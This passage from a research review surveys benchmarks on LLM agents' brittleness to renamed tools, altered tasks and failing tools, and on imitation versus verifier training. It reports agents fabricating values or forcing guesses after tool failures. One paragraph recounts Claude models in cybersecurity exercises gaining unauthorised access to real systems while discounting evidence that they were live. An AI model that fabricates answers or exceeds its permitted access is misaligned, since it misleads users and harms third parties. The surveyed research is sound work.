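The wrong form explains less in other cases. Llama-3.1-8B gained 23 points on a variant that split tools by numerical range, where other models changed by at most 7. The Qwen3.5 models and Gemma gained almost nothing from the more lenient adapter on any variant. Qwen3.5 had little to recover in most variants, and Gemma's loops on merged tools usually contained no correct action to execute.

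### Why renaming ruins some agents and not others

These old-form calls resemble a failure that Gu and colleagues found, in which agents trained by imitation kept writing "click" after the action was renamed "press". But the two failures probably come from different habits.

AgentLM's shopping runs all used the same two action names, so it could succeed without using the list of actions. General models have seen too many different names for that to work, which would explain why most of them can handle a meaningless code in place of a name as long as it comes with a description.

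The models that Liu and colleagues tested are unlikely to have memorised the function names, because the researchers wrote the domains themselves. A merged tool still lists every old name as a possible value of its operation field. When a Qwen3 model calls modify_order directly, it is following the much more general convention that a function's name is something to call. Merging breaks that convention and renaming does not, so the same model can handle new names easily and still fail with a merged tool.

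Small models can still favor familiar names. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2026) describes a method that renames tools and their parts to match patterns the model probably saw in pretraining. The method improved results on two benchmarks by up to 17% and reduced errors from schema mismatches by 80%, without retraining.

Misleading tool names lower accuracy more than meaningless ones do. Tajdini and colleagues added a slower or more expensive copy of the right tool, gave the copy the familiar name and renamed the original. The tasks required the faster or cheaper tool. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B got 24.2% of them right with the misleading names and 41.9% with neutral ones. The newer Qwen3.5-4B got 83.1% right even with the misleading names, only about a point below its original score. In a harsher test in WebShop, the researchers swapped the names "search" and "click". AgentLM-7B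 scored zero, even after training that had made it robust to synonyms.

The blog post *better models worse tools* suggests that stronger models could develop similar habits from their own developer's harness. Claude Code silently repairs many malformed calls, such as those with a wrong parameter name or an extra field. A model trained in such a harness can earn the reward with a malformed call that a stricter harness may later reject. This explanation, based on the harness's code, is plausible, but the post doesn't show how much it affects current models.

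### Are these still small changes?

A critic could object that a protocol with extra calls is a harder task, even if the final action is the same. A rough calculation shows how far this could explain the transaction results. The actions in these tasks have 2.4 arguments on average, so a transaction replaces one call with about 4.4. If every call were equally likely to go wrong, a model that originally completed 77% of the tasks would now complete

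0.77^4.4 ≈ 0.32,

or 32%. Qwen3-4B scored 28%, so the extra length could account for nearly all of its loss. But Qwen2.5-32B started at 76% and scored 77% with transactions, so longer sequences don't have to cause more errors.

Length explains the schema discovery results much less well. Each request concerns a single domain, so the agent needs only one lookup on top of an average of 2.8 actions. By the same calculation, Qwen3-4B should have scored about 70%, but it scored 7%. One sentence telling it to look up the argument names first and not guess them raised its score by 45 points, so its main problem was probably a habit of guessing.

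Several dependent lookups can be hard for Qwen3-4B, though. In a separate test modelled on problems in τ²-bench, Liu and colleagues replaced one combined lookup with a chain of three, and the model's success rate fell by 86 points.

Scores also fall sharply on variants that still need only one call per action. Merging tools, for example, lowered several models' scores by more than 40 points in the simulated domains and was the most harmful change on the existing benchmarks. The closed models also had their worst results with single-call variants. But merging is a substantial edit too. A fully merged tool in the flat form has 34 fields on average, whereas an original tool has at most four.

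If regrouped and longer tool lists are excluded as well, the remaining changes lower most general models' scores by only a few points, except when descriptions are removed on BFCL. This supports the view that capable agents lose little, but only for edits that don't reorganise the tools. Real updates sometimes do reorganise them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined eleven published changes to the interfaces of Notion, a note-taking service, and Stripe, a payments company. Six changed documentation or parameters, three added or combined neighbouring tools, and two were larger restructurings.

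## What happens when information is missing, wrong or fails to arrive

After the changes in the previous section, the agent still had nearly everything it needed, but in a different form. In real use, customers also leave out details, instructions go out of date and tools return wrong values. These conditions may require the agent to do things that the original task didn't, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent relied on a shortcut.

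### Twelve ways to alter a task

*AgentPerturb* is the broadest study of such changes. It tests missing, redundant and incorrect information in each of four sources: the user's request, the procedures the agent should follow, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the tool schema. The table gives an example of each of the twelve combinations for the invented refund shop.

| | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
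|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer leaves out the order number | The customer also describes last year's toaster delivery | The customer types the order number as "44l7", with a letter l |
| Procedures | The refund policy omits a required approval | An obsolete policy stands beside the current one | The policy gives the steps in the wrong order |
| Context | A summary of an earlier chat omits the agreed amount | The summary includes a chat about another order | The summary links the broken kettle to the wrong order |
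| Tool schema | The schema doesn't list the amount argument | The schema lists a refund tool that doesn't exist | The schema claims that find_order covers only this month's orders |

A language model writes each edit, and another checks that the edit changes only one of the four sources, keeps the task solvable with the same goal, and still lets the task run. If an edit fails any check, the software rejects it and generates a new one. When an edit removes a fact the agent needs, a simulated user supplies the fact if the agent asks.

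These checks rely largely on a language model's judgement of whether a task can be solved, so a few altered tasks may have no fair solution. They are weaker than the checks on the rewritten tool schemas in the previous section, where a reference solution had to reproduce the original actions.

### Losses for ten models

The researchers took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks across many software applications, which an agent either passes or fails. Ten models attempted every task once in its original form and once in each of the twelve altered forms, all in the Codex harness.

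| Model | APEX-Agents, original → altered | Share lost | Toolathlon, original → altered | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
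| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| *Average* | *70.3 → 55.0* | *21.8%* | *25.0 → 18.4* | *26.4%* |

Every model scored lower on both benchmarks. Original scores were a poor predictor of how much a model's score would fall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, had the highest original score on APEX-Agents and the largest drop there.

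Individual Toolathlon figures are unreliable because a single task changes a score by 4 points and each model attempted the original tasks only once. GLM-5.2's loss of 55.6%, for example, is measured against only four solved tasks. But chance is unlikely to explain the average loss, since all twenty comparisons show a loss.

The researchers also compared each model's relative loss with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. More capable models tended to lose less, but the correlation was weak and, with only ten models, not statistically significant. The three most capable models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3) lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the two DeepSeek models, which are only one index point apart, lost 4.4% and 46.6% on APEX-Agents. These results only partly support the view that capable agents lose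 little, since even GPT-5.6-Sol lost an eighth of its Toolathlon score.

For the five models with a full breakdown, the most harmful edits differed between the benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, changes to the procedures did more harm than changes to the other three sources, and redundant information did more harm than the other two types of edit. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other combination of source and type.

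### Errors that agents don't question

A false tool description seems to do more harm than a missing tool. In tests of Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a description lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake tool by 4.3. One description was rewritten so that a file-reading tool appeared to open only certain types of file. The tool still works and returns no error, so the agent gets no sign that the description is wrong. But the groups are small, and the 21.1-point drop amounts to four lost successes in 19 tasks and each of the other drops to one.

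A task from APEX-Agents shows how a missing number can turn into a confident wrong answer. The agent has to work out how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer:

added value = (X − Y) × Z,

where X is the multiple of earnings at which investors value the buyer, Y is the multiple that the buyer pays for the target company, and Z is the target's earnings. With X = 17.1, Y = 4.5 and Z = $466 million, the answer is $5,871.6 million. The edit deleted X from notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but the number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open.

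The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure. The user had asked it to hold the buyer's multiple constant, which was a clue that it needed that multiple, but the agent dismissed this as irrelevant. It answered 4.5 × 466 = $2,097 million, which is the acquisition price, not the value added. Rereading the deck or asking the user would have supplied the buyer's multiple.

The researchers found the same failure to question information when they read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the original. In 27 of them, the agent never said that a value or conclusion might be wrong. It expressed brief doubt in two, and in one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it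 through to the answer.

This audit covers one model, which the researchers chose for its large loss on APEX-Agents. Ten of the 30 failures come from that benchmark. That is far too few to account for a 41-point drop over 300 altered runs, though partial credit may explain some of the difference. The audit also leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often an agent noticed a problem and solved it.

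Agents that still succeed on altered tasks may use more tokens. Successful runs by Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average, and successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the higher average. Successful runs used the most tokens when tool schemas were incorrect.

Wrong information had much more serious consequences in several cybersecurity exercises in 2026. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the Claude models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised this explanation and concluded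 that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. For example, separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them individual tool results without the history of the run. One model stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real. Anthropic found the incidents by searching past transcripts for cases of this kind, so they are not a controlled measurement.

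### Tools that fail but leave a way through

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tools that don't work as expected. Its benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, each with one of five problems. Every task still has a way to reach the original answer, which the researchers confirmed by running a recovery path and having people review the task. The examples below again come from the refund shop, and the scores are averages over twelve models.

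| Problem | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The payment arrives as "EUR 38.00 (paid)" instead of 38 | 58% |
| Specification drift | The schema promises euros, but the tool returns cents | 42% |
| Execution failure | find_order times out | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | The order record and the payment record disagree | 32% |
| Invocation error | The software drops the order number from the agent's call | 26% |

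The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. Some of the difference in results between problems may come from the tasks themselves, because the researchers assigned each problem only to tasks that suited it.

After a first failed call, agents tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Models that retried more often were not clearly better or worse. A retry helps after a timeout but does not fix a change of units. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to work out what has gone wrong.

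*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) blocks some of the tools that an agent needs. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, too many to show at once, so the agent has to search for them. Each task takes at least five different tool calls. If the benchmark blocks the tool that looks up a refund's status, for example, the search returns a substitute that gives an error message, a nonsense value such as "tuna", or the status of the order instead of the refund. At least one route to the answer always remains.

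GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the questions correctly without blocking, about 30% when only one route was left, and 11.36% when only the longest route was left. The last figure reflects a longer task as well as unreliable tools.

Agents also overlooked useful tools they had already found. In failed runs with blocked tools, the agent had already found a useful tool in 71% of the cases where it made an unproductive call. The share was 78% without blocking, so this weakness is not specific to changed environments. Telling agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer, up to five times per task, raised most models' scores by less than 5 points.

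### Silent failures and explicit errors

In PlanBench-XL's comparison of three kinds of substitute, all four models lost the most accuracy when the substitute returned a useless value without an error. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies the difference between faults with and without an error more systematically, using a benchmark called ToolMaze. A fault in ToolMaze either gives an explicit error or silently returns a wrong value in the right format, such as a negative stock count. It affects either one call or every call to the tool.

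An agent recovers if it retries after a temporary fault, works around a permanent one, or stops when no workaround exists. The table gives average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5, after a prompt warned them about tool failures.

| | Explicit error | Silent wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Fault affects one call | 81% | 28% |
| Fault is permanent | 38% | 18% |

The temporary silent fault is the most revealing, because the agent only has to repeat the call to get the right value. Without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked and less than 6% with this fault. With the warning, which also suggested ways to recover, it completed about 28% despite the fault. When the temporary fault was an explicit error, the same warning raised completion from 49% to 75.5%, almost as high as with working tools.

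These results help explain why faults had so little effect on the most accurate agents in the study by Rabanser and colleagues. The faults were errors that the agents could see, such as a refused login.

Agents notice explicit errors much more often than plausible wrong values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected single faults into multi-turn BFCL tasks and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% where the call had worked correctly. Instructing two of the models to check every result made no difference.

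An unnoticed fault can lead an agent to make up an answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made the same tool call fail in different ways and compared the results. When the tool returned misleading partial data, four agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs. When it returned a notice that the data was unavailable, they did so in 16.0%. In one run, an agent received only half the rows of a table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was 48,750.

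Written reasoning offers some protection against fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, the fabrication rate across all faults rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Instructing agents never to make up a value reduced the rate to 13.7%, but didn't reduce fabrication when data was partial, probably because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing.

Permission errors look much worse than partial data if the verifier counts only correct answers, but partial data is more likely to mislead a user. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents found the right answer in 6.6% of runs, and in 78.1% they reported the failure honestly or gave no result. With partial data, they were right in 39.5% of runs and fabricated an answer in 38.3%.

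### Would anyone find these tasks harder?

Missing or false information would also make these tasks harder for a person, so brittleness does not explain all of the losses. The longest route in PlanBench-XL takes more work, and accuracy generally fell as solutions got longer even without blocking.

Some apparent losses may also be ordinary inconsistency between runs. Kraishan found that two runs of the same task without faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a renamed argument or a silent wrong value, the figure was about 60%, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. However, by this measure an agent that tells the user a wrong number counts as recovered if it leaves the environment in the right state. Because of the same inconsistency, some of the 30 runs in the *AgentPerturb* audit might have failed without any edit.

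ToolBench-X gives the best evidence on how much agents' failures come from limited ability. On a sample of 200 tasks, the injected problems lowered five models' success rates by 35 to 50 percentage points. When the researchers briefly explained to the failed agents what was wrong with the tools, the agents recovered 60% to 80% of the loss. Ten extra rounds without an explanation added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 84% with explanations and 52% with extra rounds.

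The agents could therefore complete most of the tasks once they knew what the problem was. But identifying the problem is part of the difficulty, and a person might miss it too. Neither ToolBench-X nor *AgentPerturb* measures how often careful people succeed at the altered tasks, so the share of the loss specific to agents is unknown.

The objection is weaker for redundant information, because the agent still has every fact it needs. Extra text can distract people too, but an agent meant for professional work should be able to handle an irrelevant paragraph. On APEX-Agents, redundant information hurt performance more than missing or incorrect information did.

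Some faults can't be detected from the response alone. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs, which programs use to query scientific databases. Eleven silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake, for example by ignoring a filter with a slightly wrong name. The returned count could be up to 691 times too large, and nothing in the response showed this.

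An agent can still catch such a fault with extra queries. If the shop's database counts orders correctly, then

N(kettle, delivered) + N(kettle, not delivered) = N(kettle),

where N is the number of orders that match the description. Suppose there are 400 kettle orders and the database ignores the delivery filter. Both counts on the left are then 400, and their sum is 800 instead of 400. Few people would run this check on every query, so failing to do so is weak evidence of brittleness.

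Difficulty does little to explain an agent's failure once it has been warned that a result is suspect. Dip and colleagues had the harness run this kind of check and warn the agent when a count failed it. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without the warning and 70.1% with it. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the figure fell to 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 59% between models. Allowing that answer without the warning had almost no effect. Many of the agents could act on the evidence but gave a number unless the prompt allowed another answer. Training may encourage this habit if it rewards agents only for giving an answer.

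In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested tasks in which no action could obtain the value the user wanted, so the agent only had to say that the lookup had failed. When the tool returned an explicit error, Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave a dishonest answer. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3% of the model's answers were dishonest, meaning that it invented a value, presented the unusable text as the answer or gave a false reason for refusing. Adding one sentence that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded cut the rate of dishonest answers across all types of failure from 14.1% to 0.9%.

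## Whether training against a verifier causes the brittleness

An agent that invents a value after a failed lookup may have learned to do so because only answers earned a reward in training. Verifier training could also teach shortcuts, because an agent that has memorised tool names earns the same reward as one that reads the descriptions. But the clearest cases of memorised names, found in experiments by Gu and colleagues, came from training agents to imitate trajectories. One influential claim is that reinforcement learning has the opposite effect.

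### The claim that reinforcement learning generalises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed a rule in each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model had to follow written directions through city streets. It chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

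Both methods used the same amount of computation and started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some supervised training. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rule.

| Task under the changed rule | Starting checkpoint | After more imitation | After verifier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
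| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The navigation results are striking because the starting checkpoint could already handle relative directions. More imitation destroyed that ability, while verifier training improved it.

However, verifier training did not fix the problem when Chu and colleagues started from a model that had already had too much imitation training. The model kept applying the training rule, and its score under the new rule didn't recover. As in the refund shop, when all the sampled runs follow the same rule, comparing them produces no training signal to change it. Developers often use imitation first and verifier training second, so a habit from the first stage could survive the second.

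### Did imitation get a fair test?

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) blame the brittleness on the training prompts rather than the training method. They used the same card game, along with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban prompts always called the four moves up, down, left and right. The test prompts replaced these words with letters, numbers or a mixture of arbitrary symbols, and explained what each one meant.

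There is also a "fake" environment, in which the prompt lists the new names but the game accepts only the old ones. An agent can succeed there only by ignoring the new names and using the old ones. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B in Sokoban.

| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, moves only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
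| Imitation, with written reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 3% |
| Verifier training | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 0% |

The agent trained to imitate only moves still played well, but it ignored the new names completely. When Lin and colleagues gave the moves different names in each training example, the same kind of imitation training produced scores of 84% to 92% with unfamiliar names, so imitation doesn't have to produce this habit. Much of the apparent advantage of verifier training also disappears when the imitated runs include reasoning, except with the arbitrary symbols.

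Agents trained against a verifier also did worse after renaming. Qwen lost between 14 and 35 points, and Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned the game less well, fell from 43% to between 10% and 28%. These agents had some imitation training first, which may have caused part of the drop. Every method's scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each one's best checkpoint using its average score on the tests.

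A second objection is that reinforcement learning usually gets more data. In a typical comparison, it samples eight attempts at each question, while imitation sees one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Verifier training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did worse with one solution per question, but it caught up when trained on the same total number of attempts, about 138,000, including some 98,000 with wrong answers.

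Imitating a mixture of sources worked better than verifier training, but 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained against a verifier. The imitating model may have inherited some of the benefits of reinforcement learning. The experiments also used single questions without tools, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent will read a tool's description.

### One agent trained both ways

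Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, once by imitation and once with GRPO, using similar amounts of computation. Their sandbox contains places in Beijing and twelve tools for looking up phone numbers, coordinates, districts, ticket prices and distances. Finding a place's location from its phone number, for example, takes one call to get the name and another to get the coordinates. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers, so the model can't answer from memory.

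There are 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks, which draw on separate sets of places. The agents trained in the ordinary sandbox only, and then faced these changes:

- **Synonyms:** a tool gets a new name with the same meaning.
- **Random names:** a tool gets a name such as Tool_a2fb but keeps its description.
- **Misleading names:** the familiar tool's description now rules out its old use, and a tool with a new name does the job. For example, the old distance tool returns only the distance between Beijing and Shanghai.
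- **Irrelevant text:** the request comes with a long, chatty preamble.
- **Empty result:** a tool returns nothing, and the agent has to try another.
- **Redirection:** a tool returns an error that names its replacement.
- **Reversed order:** the lookups run in the opposite direction, so the agent needs a different sequence of calls.

The table shows the accuracy of the untrained model and of both agents at the end of training, with drops rounded to whole points. The figures for changes to names and tool results are averages over three tests that each alter one tool. Many tasks don't need the altered tool, so the drop on tasks that do need it is larger than the average.

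| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Drop | Verifier training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.3 | 82.3 | – | 91.4 | – |
| Synonyms | 27.2 | 78.5 | 4 | 90.3 | 1 |
| Random names | 22.4 | 65.2 | 17 | 86.0 | 5 |
| Misleading names | 20.8 | 49.8 | 32 | 68.7 | 23 |
| Irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 7 | 61.0 | 30 |
| Empty result | 19.8 | 55.2 | 27 | 62.5 | 29 |
| Redirection | 23.1 | 57.3 | 25 | 89.1 | 2 |
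| Reversed order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43 | 43.6 | 48 |

When tool names were misleading, the imitation-trained agent called the obsolete tools nearly five times as often as the verifier-trained agent, whose rate matched the untrained model's. Verifier training therefore doesn't seem to have made the agent more reliant on the old names, although its score still fell by 23 points.

The difference is largest when the environment gives the agent instructions. In one run, the distance tool returned an error with a new requirement to use mode 3. The verifier-trained agent repeated the call with mode 3. The imitation agent made up a meaning for the new mode and looked up a phone number instead.

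Lv and colleagues also score how readily an agent changes course after a tool fails, with 1 meaning immediately. When the error came with redirection, the untrained model averaged 0.90, the verifier-trained agent 0.99 and the imitation agent only 0.21, so imitation had largely removed an ability the model already had. When the error came with no advice, the averages were 0.57, 0.37 and 0.08 respectively, so verifier training also made the model less likely to explore, but much less so than imitation did.

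One suggestion is that imitation teaches an agent to carry on regardless of what its tools return, because every tool works in the recordings it learns from. Reinforcement learning penalises an agent that ignores an error. This is plausible, but the verifier-trained agent also made its own mistakes in training and saw basic error codes, which the clean recordings lacked. Recordings that included errors and recoveries might also have taught the imitation agent not to ignore errors.

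Irrelevant text is a serious exception to the idea that reinforcement learning generalises better. It lowered the verifier-trained agent's score by 30 points and the imitation agent's by 7, leaving the imitation agent 14 points ahead. This exception matters because long preambles are a far more common problem than tools with names like Tool_a2fb.

Both trained agents lost about half of their successes when the order of the lookups was reversed. The documentation gave the new order, but they often acted as though the old one still applied. Some loss is reasonable because the agent has to plan a different route, but the untrained model lost only about a third of its successes. The difference suggests that the trained agents had learned the old sequence as a fixed routine.

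To check whether these patterns were specific to the sandbox, the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both agents. The same patterns appeared.

### Does more training make it worse?

Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as training continues. With misleading names, the verifier-trained agent's drop grew from 6 points after 40 training steps to 23 after 280. With empty results, it grew from 16 to 29. The imitation agent's drop with misleading names was already 31 points at its first checkpoint and barely changed after that.

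The drop grew even though the verifier-trained agent also improved in the changed environment. Over the same 240 steps, its accuracy rose from 48% to 69% with misleading names and from 38% to 62% with empty results, but its accuracy in the original environment rose faster. The later checkpoint is therefore the better choice in either environment, though its original score is probably a less reliable guide to how it will perform after a change.

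Imitation sometimes made the agent less accurate than it was before training. With the lookups reversed, its accuracy fell from 20% to 13% after 400 steps, then rose to 40% by the end. The verifier-trained agent scored at least as well as the untrained model on that test at every checkpoint.

### Answers to impossible tasks

Some of the tests have no solution. In one, a tool the agent needs returns a fatal error and no other tool can replace it. The untrained model correctly refused in 12.2% of cases and the imitation agent in 0.2%. The verifier-trained agent also refused too rarely, but it failed in a different way.

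When the distance tool was unavailable, the imitation agent wrote that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres and never mentioned the error. The verifier-trained agent noted that the tool was unavailable, proposed to assume a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise", and submitted that as its answer. In another run, it correctly reported that it could not calculate the distance.

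Lv and colleagues attribute these forced answers to the reward, which presumes that every task is solvable. Their reward was

R = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format score.

Suppose the agent is stuck on a training task and has a probability q of guessing correctly. A well-formatted guess earns 0.8q + 0.2 on average. A refusal earns at most 0.2, for its format, because every training task has an answer and a refusal is never correct. Guessing therefore earns more than refusing whenever there is some chance of being right. An agent that carries the habit of guessing into an impossible task will recognise the error and still produce a number.

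The mechanism fits the transcripts, but the reward can't be the whole explanation, because the imitation agent was trained without one and refused even less often. The two kinds of training shared a set of tasks that all had answers. Adding examples of refusal to the imitation data, as part of a remedy called Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, almost eliminated the problem for that agent. The corresponding experiment for verifier training would include impossible tasks and reward the agent for refusing them. The untrained model also gave an answer in most of these cases, so the habit existed before either kind of training.

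The agents also differed when the request was incomplete. When a user asked for the district of a place without naming the place, the imitation agent called no tool and answered "adname", the label of the database field. The verifier-trained agent tried a lookup, found no record and answered "Unknown". On another request, which lacked half of a coordinate, the verifier-trained agent filled in the missing number itself and reported the resulting distance.

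### Training in one environment and testing in another

Training can teach an agent to handle a renamed tool without helping it in a different environment. Xi and colleagues tested transfer between environments by training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time. The five environments were WebShop, SearchQA (question answering), TextCraft, ALFWorld and BabyAI (moving around a grid and handling objects). These tasks are entirely different, so a low score in a new environment doesn't mean that the agent relied on a shortcut.

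In the training environment, the gains ranged from 15 to 79 points, and they carried over to harder tasks of the same kind. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, so it had learned much more than the answers to its training tasks.

In the other four environments, the average gain was only 3.32 points for the 3B model and 3.44 for the 7B model. These averages cover 40 combinations of model, training environment and test environment. Scores rose in 28 and fell in 12, but only three fell by more than 5 points.

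Some gains were large. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste the user's whole request into the search box, while the trained model had learned to search for the important details. In the other direction, training on WebShop added only about 2 points on SearchQA.

SearchQA also offers some evidence on forced answers. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the agents' failures there, and it labelled 23.8% as guessing or fabrication for agents trained in SearchQA and 21.2% for agents trained elsewhere. Guessing therefore made up a similar share of failures in both groups, so it can occur without a change of environment.

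### The BabyAI case

Training in BabyAI transferred worst, cutting the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 before training to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the lists of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. They argue that the agent came to depend on these lists, planned less, and struggled in environments without them.

Such a dependence would be a shortcut, since picking from a list works only where the environment provides one. But the explanation comes from analysing the agent's behaviour, and some other results are hard to reconcile with it. The 3B model was trained with the same lists, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The 7B model also improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, neither of which provides lists, although the 3B model's ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Training one copy of each model in BabyAI with the lists and another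 without them would show whether the lists are the cause.

The harm to WebShop performance also depends on the model's earlier training. The 7B model's WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0 when it trained in BabyAI after TextCraft. When it trained in WebShop first, its score barely changed during BabyAI training, going from 86.5 to 86.4. BabyAI training seems to have disrupted a general ability to cope with an unfamiliar shop, while leaving skills learned directly in WebShop intact.

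### Failing to gain and getting worse

For most combinations, the small average gains found by Xi and colleagues show only that skills learned in one environment were of little use in another. These gains are sometimes taken as a sign that verifier training makes agents brittle, but an agent isn't brittle just because training on one task fails to improve it at an unrelated one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) draws a similar distinction between retaining old abilities and acquiring new ones, and points out that many comparisons of imitation and reinforcement learning measure only retention.

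Verifier training can still make an agent worse in other environments, perhaps more often than those averages suggest. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments at a time. In their preliminary experiments, scores in the other environments fell as the score in the training environment rose. They had first given the model some training in WebShop, where it otherwise scored close to zero. For one of their two starting checkpoints, they had also used imitation on several environments. The model therefore had recently learned skills that it could lose, which may partly explain why their results look worse than those of Xi and colleagues.

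The damage depended on how the agents were trained. Letting the model reason step by step didn't always raise its score in the training environment, but it helped preserve performance elsewhere. Imitation training before reinforcement learning preserved performance in the environments it covered but led to larger losses in others. Training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles prepared agents better for SciWorld's science laboratory than training on ALFWorld's household tasks did, even though the household tasks look much more like laboratory work. The researchers attribute this to how much information each observation contains and how difficult the planning is, but with only four environments, other differences could be responsible.

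The evidence that verifier training makes agents brittle to renamed and rearranged tools is weaker than the evidence that imitating unvaried recordings does. Imitation often reduced abilities the untrained model already had, such as following an error message's advice. After verifier training, the agent mostly performed better than it had before, even where the changes caused a large drop in its performance, though the training added little protection against silent failures or a new order of steps.

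All of these experiments used models with between 3 and 11 billion parameters, usually trained on one or a few tasks. Developers of the leading models presumably use far more verifier training across many more environments. If such training alone made agents brittle, the leading models should be among the most fragile, yet the coding agents that Mahmud and colleagues tested lost only about 2 points on average when their repositories were rewritten. Those agents differ from the small ones in size, data and variety of training, so we can't tell which of these protected them.

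## Whether training in varied environments removes it

If agents become brittle because they train in one environment, an obvious remedy is to vary the environment so that memorising one tool name no longer earns the reward. Varied training reduces many of the drops in performance, some almost to zero. It is less clear whether it also prepares agents for changes not seen in training.

### One schema or seven

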